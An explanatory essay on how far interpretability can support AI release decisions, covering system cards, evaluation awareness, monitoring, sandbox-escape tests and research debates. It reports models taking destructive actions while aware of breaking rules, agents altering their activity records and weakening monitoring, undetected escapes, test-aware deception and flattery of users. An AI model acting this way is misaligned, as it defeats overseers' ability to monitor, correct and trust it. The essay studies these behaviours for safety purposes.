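If a model has a 10% chance of having a problem, a clean result from the weakest tool barely lowers that chance. One from a tool that catches 60% of problems cuts it by more than half, and lowering it to 1% requires a tool that catches about 91%. An alarm changes the chance much more, and even one from the weakest tool raises it from 10% to 31%. Poor tools are therefore more useful for prompting further investigation than for declaring a model safe.

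A second tool helps only if it can catch problems the first one misses. If each tool catches 60% of problems and their errors are independent, a second clean result lowers the chance that the model has a problem from 4.5% to about 1.9%. If the second tool misses exactly the same problems as the first, the chance stays at 4.5%. Several of the tools described earlier read the same activations and depend on similar assumptions about features, so their errors are probably not independent.

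Confidence after a clean inspection depends as much on how likely a problem was beforehand as on the tool. Mills observed in September that AI models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. These trends could offset each other. Suppose better training halves the chance of a problem from 10% to 5%, while the detection rate falls from 60% to 20%. The chance of a problem after a clean result would then be 4.2%, hardly different from the 4.5% before these changes.

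No developer can fill in this table for a real model. The 10% is an assumption, and detection rates in auditing games vary widely with the tool and the planted flaw and may not apply to flaws that nobody planted. But the calculation shows what a developer would have to estimate before a statement such as "our inspection found no hidden goals" could have a precise meaning.

### What developers inspected before release

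Developers publish their safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's cards include the most inspection. The company has inspected its models since at least Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to audit that model before its release, and found cases in which it appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

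Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, which it presented in April 2026 as its most capable frontier model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The researchers estimated which features influenced the output by calculating how sensitive the output was to each one.

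*Section 4a*, a summary of the same model's alignment assessment, reports that features for rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation were regularly active while the model did something it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. This was an alarm in the table's terms. The assessment still concluded that the model had no coherent misaligned goals, though it accepted that some risk remained. Both findings can be true, because a model can represent an action as forbidden and still take it only to finish a task. But the first depends on the features being labelled correctly, and the second on the tools being able to find a coherent misaligned goal if there were one.

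Anthropic also made inspection a formal part of its decision to use Mythos Preview inside the company. It introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use the model in agentic tools, and the review team included interpretability researchers.

The findings for Mythos 5 were similar. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Testers could see the actions without any inspection, but inspection added evidence against the explanation that the model hadn't realised it was breaking a rule. This evidence is useful when deciding how to retrain a model, since teaching it the rules won't help if it already knows them.

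Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Inspection had already revealed signs of knowing rule-breaking in earlier models, but the rating changed because of real actions on real systems.

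Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" and referred to the August risk report for the reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that reasoning for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the report itself. Anthropic's public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), bases its safety claims mainly on the behavioural audit, which it calls the company's most comprehensive alignment test. Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far. The announcement also mentions outside testing, but METR (2026) studied how far the model could speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

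Mythos 5.2, released in November, had a more systematic inspection. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge model scored how far the internal readouts linked a given state to what the model did. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the share of transcripts that reached this score for evaluation awareness:

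| Model | Transcripts where awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

AISI's 96% counts cases where the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, while Anthropic's figure counts those where the suspicion apparently affected what it did. If we threw out 43% of an audit with 2,000 clean trials, the remaining 1,140 would give an upper bound of 0.26% instead of 0.15%. The loss is modest only if the readouts catch every affected trial.

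cheema's main objection is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A model that suspects a test might refuse a request it would otherwise have carried out, or it might attack a real person whom it takes for a simulated one. Researchers could investigate this by suppressing the internal representation of being in a test and running the same scenarios again. Anthropic has done this with a Mythos model, and deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in other recent models. Such an experiment has its own weakness, because changing activations can disrupt other things, but it addresses the question that matters for the release decision.

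Inspection does not seem to have decided the rating for Mythos 5.2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is still low, but calls these assessments ultimately "a function of vibes". Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes an overall judgment, and it has published no rule for how much an inspection result should count.

OpenAI and Google have reported more about their models' written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than earlier versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents also tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal workloads. Their written reasoning was still transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. These findings all came from what the models wrote and did.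 Google does use probes to inspect Gemini's activations, but their purpose is to catch misuse by users.

### Could inspection make up for weaker monitoring?

If tests before release are inconclusive, developers can still catch problems after deployment. One language model now commonly monitors another by reading its actions, its chain of thought or both. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

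Anthropic's search for incidents shows that an inspection can miss misconduct. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four break-ins. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that this search had overlooked, and the company didn't find it until August. For the larger search, a simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed those. This search depended on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by another, and the two might share blind spots.

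AISI tested monitoring more directly by telling models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with 32% for an unnamed newer model and under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

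Reading the chain of thought would give a monitor more evidence, but models can now do more without writing out their reasoning, and OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less when told they are being monitored. Better inspection would help as these other sources of evidence get worse.

For AISI's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities, and reviewed the literature. They identified more than twenty ways in which people's ability to oversee AI could decline. They call inspection a promising backstop, but judge it not yet mature enough to compensate for losses of oversight elsewhere. Tools more advanced than probes are useful for experimental audits, but not yet suitable for broad use where safety depends on them.

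This is expert judgment, not a measurement, and the experts disagreed about a good deal. Some of their disputes bear directly on releases, including whether honeypot results are informative and whether monitoring actions and blocking suspicious ones is enough to prevent harm. If monitoring and blocking are enough, developers need less evidence that a model is trustworthy. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track the properties that oversight depends on, preserve them where they can, and invest in newer methods as fallbacks.

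UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which accompanied the report, found that existing techniques largely work well for today's models. The institute was concerned that they work because of properties that may not last, such as reasoning in text and a limited ability to game tests. Its December results supported this concern.

### The comparison with medicine and engineering

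One argument for trusting models despite limited inspection is that people already rely on many things nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Engineers test aircraft in wind tunnels partly because they can't calculate turbulent airflow exactly. If thorough testing is enough to justify using an anaesthetic, it may also be enough to justify deploying a language model.

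The comparison with medicine holds for failures that are fairly common, easy to notice and limited in their effects. If a model tends to give wrong tax advice or write faulty code, testers can measure how often, and users will report cases that the testers missed. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a certain side effect, its rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the 3/n rule, so regulators keep collecting reports once the drug is on sale. Merck didn't need a complete theory of the painkiller Vioxx to withdraw it in 2004, five years after its launch, when a longer trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

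Confidence in a drug depends partly on time, because evidence accumulates while the drug remains the same molecule for decades. AI developers give themselves much less time. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only a few weeks after Mythos 5.1, and experience with one model is weaker evidence about the next.

Drug trials also depend on the drug behaving the same way in ordinary use. A molecule can't detect that it is in a trial, but patients and doctors know they are in one. Their expectations affect the results, so researchers hide from them who is receiving the real drug. Testers can try to hide a test from a language model too, but the model may detect it from the task itself.

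Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed this. Researchers discovered the excess emissions by measuring them during ordinary driving, and investigators later found the responsible code. For a language model, monitoring in use corresponds to the road measurements, and a reliable inspection would correspond to reading the code. Inspecting a model is harder because its mechanisms, unlike Volkswagen's software, are not written in a language that engineers can read.

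Confidence in a deployed model is hardest to justify for rare disasters. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Manufacturers instead test individual parts, analyze how the parts work together, and calculate how likely several are to fail at once. Nobody can do that calculation for a large language model, because it would require knowing what the parts do and how each one affects the rest.

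## Why do inspection tools lag behind model capability, and are they catching up?

AI developers have to work out what a model's parts do after training it, whereas the engineers who calculate how often an aircraft will fail know what each part does because they designed it. Developers may release a newer model before they get very far in understanding the current one. In 2025, Amodei described this as a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and thought interpretability was behind.

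### What would have to be compared

Capability is fairly easy to track, because a model's answers to a set of questions are either right or wrong. AISI, for example, could measure how much better OpenAI's models had become at silent mathematics in one generation. Researchers have no agreed scale for how well they understand a model, so they can't measure the gap between capability and understanding.

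There is good evidence that tools lag behind in the sense that developers can't use them to answer the questions they need answered now. This evidence includes the auditing experiments and the judgment of the experts AISI consulted. It is harder to tell whether the tools are falling further behind. To find out, researchers would have to run the same kind of blind audit on each generation of models, using the best tools of the time. If auditors found six of ten hidden flaws in 2025 and again in 2026, the tools would have kept pace, even if the newer models were much more complicated. The auditing games so far have used different models, flaws and rules, so their results can't be compared this way.

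The evidence on whether inspection tools are catching up is partial and mixed. Explanations of small tasks have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain how GPT-2 Small picks the right name in sentences about Mary and John. At 64 channels per head, the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it left out the MLP blocks. Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that OpenAI can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, OpenAI did this in models it had trained to be easy to read.

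The news about the most capable models is less encouraging. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing models is "starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*).

### Why capability has moved faster

In January 2025, more than twenty researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups (Sharkey et al.) listed what their field lacked, including methods for taking a network apart, ways to validate explanations, automation, practical applications and governance. These needs depend on each other. For instance, automatic descriptions of features are of little use if the features are the wrong units.

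Developers of language models can train a larger model on more text and expect the loss to fall, and they can measure that loss on every token without relying on human judgment. Interpretability researchers have no comparable number to improve. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for a given number of active features. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had not known what a lower error meant unless it was zero. They learned more by trying SAEs on practical tasks. For example, they had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

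Most of the tools also fit only one model. An SAE learns directions in a particular model's activations, and another model arranges its activations differently. Building tools for each model can take a lot of work. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) includes SAEs and transcoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size comes in two versions, and the ten models have about 89 billion parameters in total. Google DeepMind trained more than a trillion parameters to make the tools, over eleven times as many.

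These parameters come from the SAEs' encoders and decoders. If a model's residual stream has 5,000 entries, an SAE with 262,000 features at one point in one layer needs 262,000 × 5,000 weights for its encoder and the same number for its decoder, or about 2.6 billion in total.

Storing the activations also takes a lot of space. At two bytes per number, 5,000 entries take up 10,000 bytes per token, so a billion tokens require 10 terabytes, compared with about 4 gigabytes for the text itself. Recording three points in each of 60 layers brings the total to 1.8 petabytes. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes for the whole project. Researchers can avoid storing activations by rerunning the model whenever they need them, but this takes more computation.

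Closely related models take less work to cover. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that the team adapted the SAEs for the base models to the chat versions instead of training new ones. Researchers who use the logit lens or study individual neurons don't need to train SAEs.

Capability gains make the old inspection problems larger and also add new ones, because people now use models differently. An attribution graph explains one token on one prompt, but an AI agent may write tens of thousands of tokens, call outside tools and react to the results. Any of those steps could be the one that matters. Nanda and colleagues report that most existing techniques struggle with this sort of behaviour.

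A shortage of researchers explains less of the lag than it used to. Wiblin, a podcaster who interviewed Nanda, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and VandeHei and Allen report that every leading developer now has a team studying its own models. A few hundred researchers is still a small number for a problem this size, but adding more would not by itself settle how to recognise a correct explanation.

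### Who is allowed to look inside

Most of these researchers can't examine the most capable models, because the developers keep the weights private. Outside groups that test models before release often get little more access than a customer. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this is no longer enough now that models can recognise tests. It asks for several kinds of access:

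| Access | What an outside evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| The raw chain of thought | See whether the model writes that it suspects a test |
| Permission to fine-tune | Check for abilities that the model is hiding |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | Look for tendencies that safety training suppresses |
| Activations | Use probes and other inspection tools |
| Steering | Weaken the model's internal representation of being tested and repeat the test |

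In support, Apollo Research cites its work with OpenAI on the o3 model. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the model's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in another set of runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer can't edit a model's reasoning this way, so the experiment is good evidence for the value of deeper access, though it required editing text rather than reading activations.

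The case for access to activations rests more on Anthropic's examination of Mythos Preview. The model wrote that it might be in a test in 0.8% of cases, while internal tools indicated unspoken awareness in 6.5%. An evaluator who could read only the chain of thought would have missed most of this awareness. The 6.5% figure is less certain, since nobody can directly check what a model believes.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already lists access to activations among the things a company's own evaluators may need. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have equivalent access unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo tests models for AI companies, so it would benefit from such a rule. Companies reasonably worry about theft and trade secrets, which Apollo thinks isolated testing environments could address.

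In September 2026, Anthropic took a step towards this by promising outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If that includes the tools Anthropic's interpretability staff use, it would give Apollo Research what it asks for at one company. Better access would mainly let outsiders check developers' claims, but would not make the tools more accurate.

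### Tools that anyone can use

Researchers without access to private models can work on open ones, and the tools for these have improved. Google DeepMind believed that Gemma Scope 2 was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI developer. It covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model, and researchers can use it to study chat behaviour such as refusals and jailbreaks. Few university groups could afford to train the full set of tools themselves.

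Coverage is thinnest for circuit tracing, the most ambitious kind of analysis. Google DeepMind supplied cross-layer transcoders, the tool behind Anthropic's most readable circuits, only for the two smallest model sizes. For larger models, researchers have to combine separate transcoders for each layer. The team also warned that tracing circuits can take so much computation that users may prefer dictionaries of 16,000 features to the richer ones with 262,000.

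Anthropic has released tools for open models too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their training code and natural language autoencoders for several popular models. In October 2026, Anthropic described a more reliable version of the J-lens, called J++. The original averages its tables of effects over many token positions, some of which add mostly noise. J++ sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate table for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, it mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In the researchers' tests, J++ was better at showing intermediate reasoning steps that the model didn't write out. The code, the lenses and a demonstration are public.

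Improvements like this need few resources and spread quickly, and anyone can test them. But a method that works on a 27-billion-parameter model may not work on a much larger commercial one, and outsiders can't check whether it does.

### Models that are easier to read

OpenAI found its quotation-mark circuit through a different approach, training a model to be easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily take part in many unrelated calculations.

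The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping it accurate. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head calls for two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the cut-off is 0.15:

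| Code so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket, which is wrong |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets, which is wrong |

These numbers are made up, but Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits they had not analysed. This is one of the clearest cases of researchers using a mechanism to predict behaviour that nobody had seen.

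A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the approach ever to produce a leading model, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

Circuits also become harder to trace as tasks get more complicated. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which matter for the task. The bracket circuit has 283, or 1,500 counting the minor components left out of the researchers' description. The researchers chose both circuits partly because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

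The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one to make the work useful for ordinary models. "Bridges" translate between the two models' activations at every layer. The researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A second experiment had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a small, four-layer model, so the results are preliminary. The researchers suggest building a bridged model that covers only one important subject, such as deception, because building one that explains everything a leading model does would cost too much.

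*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies this idea to individual weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, while the zero weights need no explanation. This isn't true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model included for comparison. The result supports the view that sparse training removes much of the entanglement, but it also shows how much remains in the models people use.

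### AI agents as interpretability researchers

More capable AI systems could help inspection catch up by doing the inspecting. If explaining the circuit behind each behaviour takes a day, one person working 220 days a year would need about 45 years to explain 10,000 behaviours. A thousand AI agents working at the same speed would need ten days.

Agents already do part of this work. They ran the experiments behind Goodfire's neuron descriptions, and Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to choose which neurons to use as detectors. Anthropic reports that autonomous agents outperformed human researchers on the open alignment problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

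That problem suits automation because researchers can score each proposal by testing the model it produces. An explanation of a mechanism is much harder to score. If 5% of the agents' 10,000 explanations were wrong, someone would have to find the 500 bad ones, and the usual tests can miss them. More labour also can't extract information that a tool doesn't provide. Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better ways to use three inspection tools, but the tools still didn't help predict natural mistakes. Gao and colleagues suspect that automated research is held back mainly by a lack of good units to describe, so they see sparse circuits as a natural complement to it.

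Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so a developer that relies on such teams to inspect its next model would need some reason to trust their reports. The same agents can also speed up capability research, so automating inspection doesn't necessarily narrow the gap.

### Where the 2027 target stands

In April 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is more modest than full understanding. His larger ambition was an "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He bet strongly that the field would achieve this within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By these estimates, such AI could arrive three to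 nine years before the scan.

By December 2026, the published evidence fell well short of the 2027 goal. Anthropic was inspecting its models before release, but the tools had proved unreliable in auditing experiments. Nobody can say whether a tool has found "most" of a model's problems, either, because nobody knows how many an ordinary model has. Anthropic could make the goal testable by having auditors inspect each model before release, recording their warnings, and counting how many of the problems discovered later the auditors had identified.

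Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by taking them apart, but had moved over the previous year towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring activations for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team considers this work urgent partly because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

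A tool can detect a problem without explaining the whole model, so this isn't necessarily a retreat from the target. But it suggests that Anthropic no longer expects models to be fully understood soon enough to solve its present problems.

Amodei now also wants to slow the growth of model capability. In September 2026, he wrote that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. He thought that even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists the ability to look inside a model among the things that determine whether people lose control of it, along with careful training and developers' willingness to hold a model back.

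### Useful tools or full understanding?

Nanda once believed that interpretability offered a realistic route to highly reliable protection against a deceptive AI, but in 2025 he argued against this view. He thought its supporters held behavioural tests to a stricter standard than inspection. They are right that a deceptive model can say whatever its testers want to hear, but inspection also has serious weaknesses. To show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, researchers would have to know that they hadn't missed one, and nobody can say whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough.

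Nanda did not recommend giving up on inspection. It can still make deception harder and riskier for a model, especially if it catches problems that tests miss. It may be most useful with systems that are powerful but not yet far beyond human ability. Nanda also said that a new way of training models, or large numbers of AI researchers, could change the outlook. He said he would be shocked if probes could detect problems with more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations and on new generations of models, and such a result would count strongly against his view.

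Because of this argument, Nanda and his colleagues changed their strategy. They recommend choosing a practical task where success would show real progress, trying the simplest methods first, and developing complicated tools only if those fail. Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

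The true rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 8%, since the change only partly suppressed the model's awareness and may have had side effects. But the change showed that the 0% was misleading, and the researchers didn't need to know how Claude recognises tests to find this out. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them. More results like this would favour the practical approach, but it would look much weaker if such fixes stopped working from one model generation to the next and nobody could tell why.

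Gao expects that kind of trouble. In an essay that gives his personal view, not OpenAI's official position, he compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. Future AI may also look very different from today's, and researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

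Gao proposes starting with an understandable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this type, from 2018. Any mechanisms that recur in GPT-2 could make that model easier to understand, and so on through later models. The commenter who objected that certainty would require accounting for the entire model also considered the more modest goal of giving better-supported answers to particular questions, but found it hard to see how this differs from the practical approach. Another reader argued that full understanding could achieve more in the long run, because a model trained against a simple detector may learn to evade it.

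The best evidence for Gao's view would be a complete explanation of a small language model that could replace the model without making its predictions worse. The evidence would be stronger if the same mechanisms then turned up in commercial models, as the weakness with long lists did in ordinary ones. If sparse models stay readable only at small sizes, that would count against his view. Gao and colleagues admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, and Nanda's team saw no sign in 2025 that sparse models would become efficient enough to compete.

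Chris Potts was unimpressed by Goodfire's essay on neurons but firmly supports the field, and answers several common objections to it in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Potts responds to the objection that neural networks are too complex to understand by arguing that biologists study far messier systems, which they didn't build and can't control as precisely. Potts also disputes the claim that analysis never improves anything, citing changes in network design that came from studying how models work. For example, careful study of how transformers track word order helped researchers find methods that work on much longer texts.

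These replies are good reasons to continue the research, but they don't show that it makes AI safer, as Potts concedes. In 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced the causes without any known analysis of circuits, and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. Potts wrote that it would have been convincing if interpretability had played a meaningful role in that case. To judge a particular model's risk, Potts would rely on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

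That day may already have come for some tests. Within four months of Potts's essay, Nanda and colleagues cited the Sonnet 4.5 case, where inspection exposed a problem with a real model before release. This is close to the success story Potts was looking for, although the first warning was still behavioural, an implausibly good score. In a stronger case, inspection would give the first warning, other evidence would confirm it, and the developer would change the model as a result.
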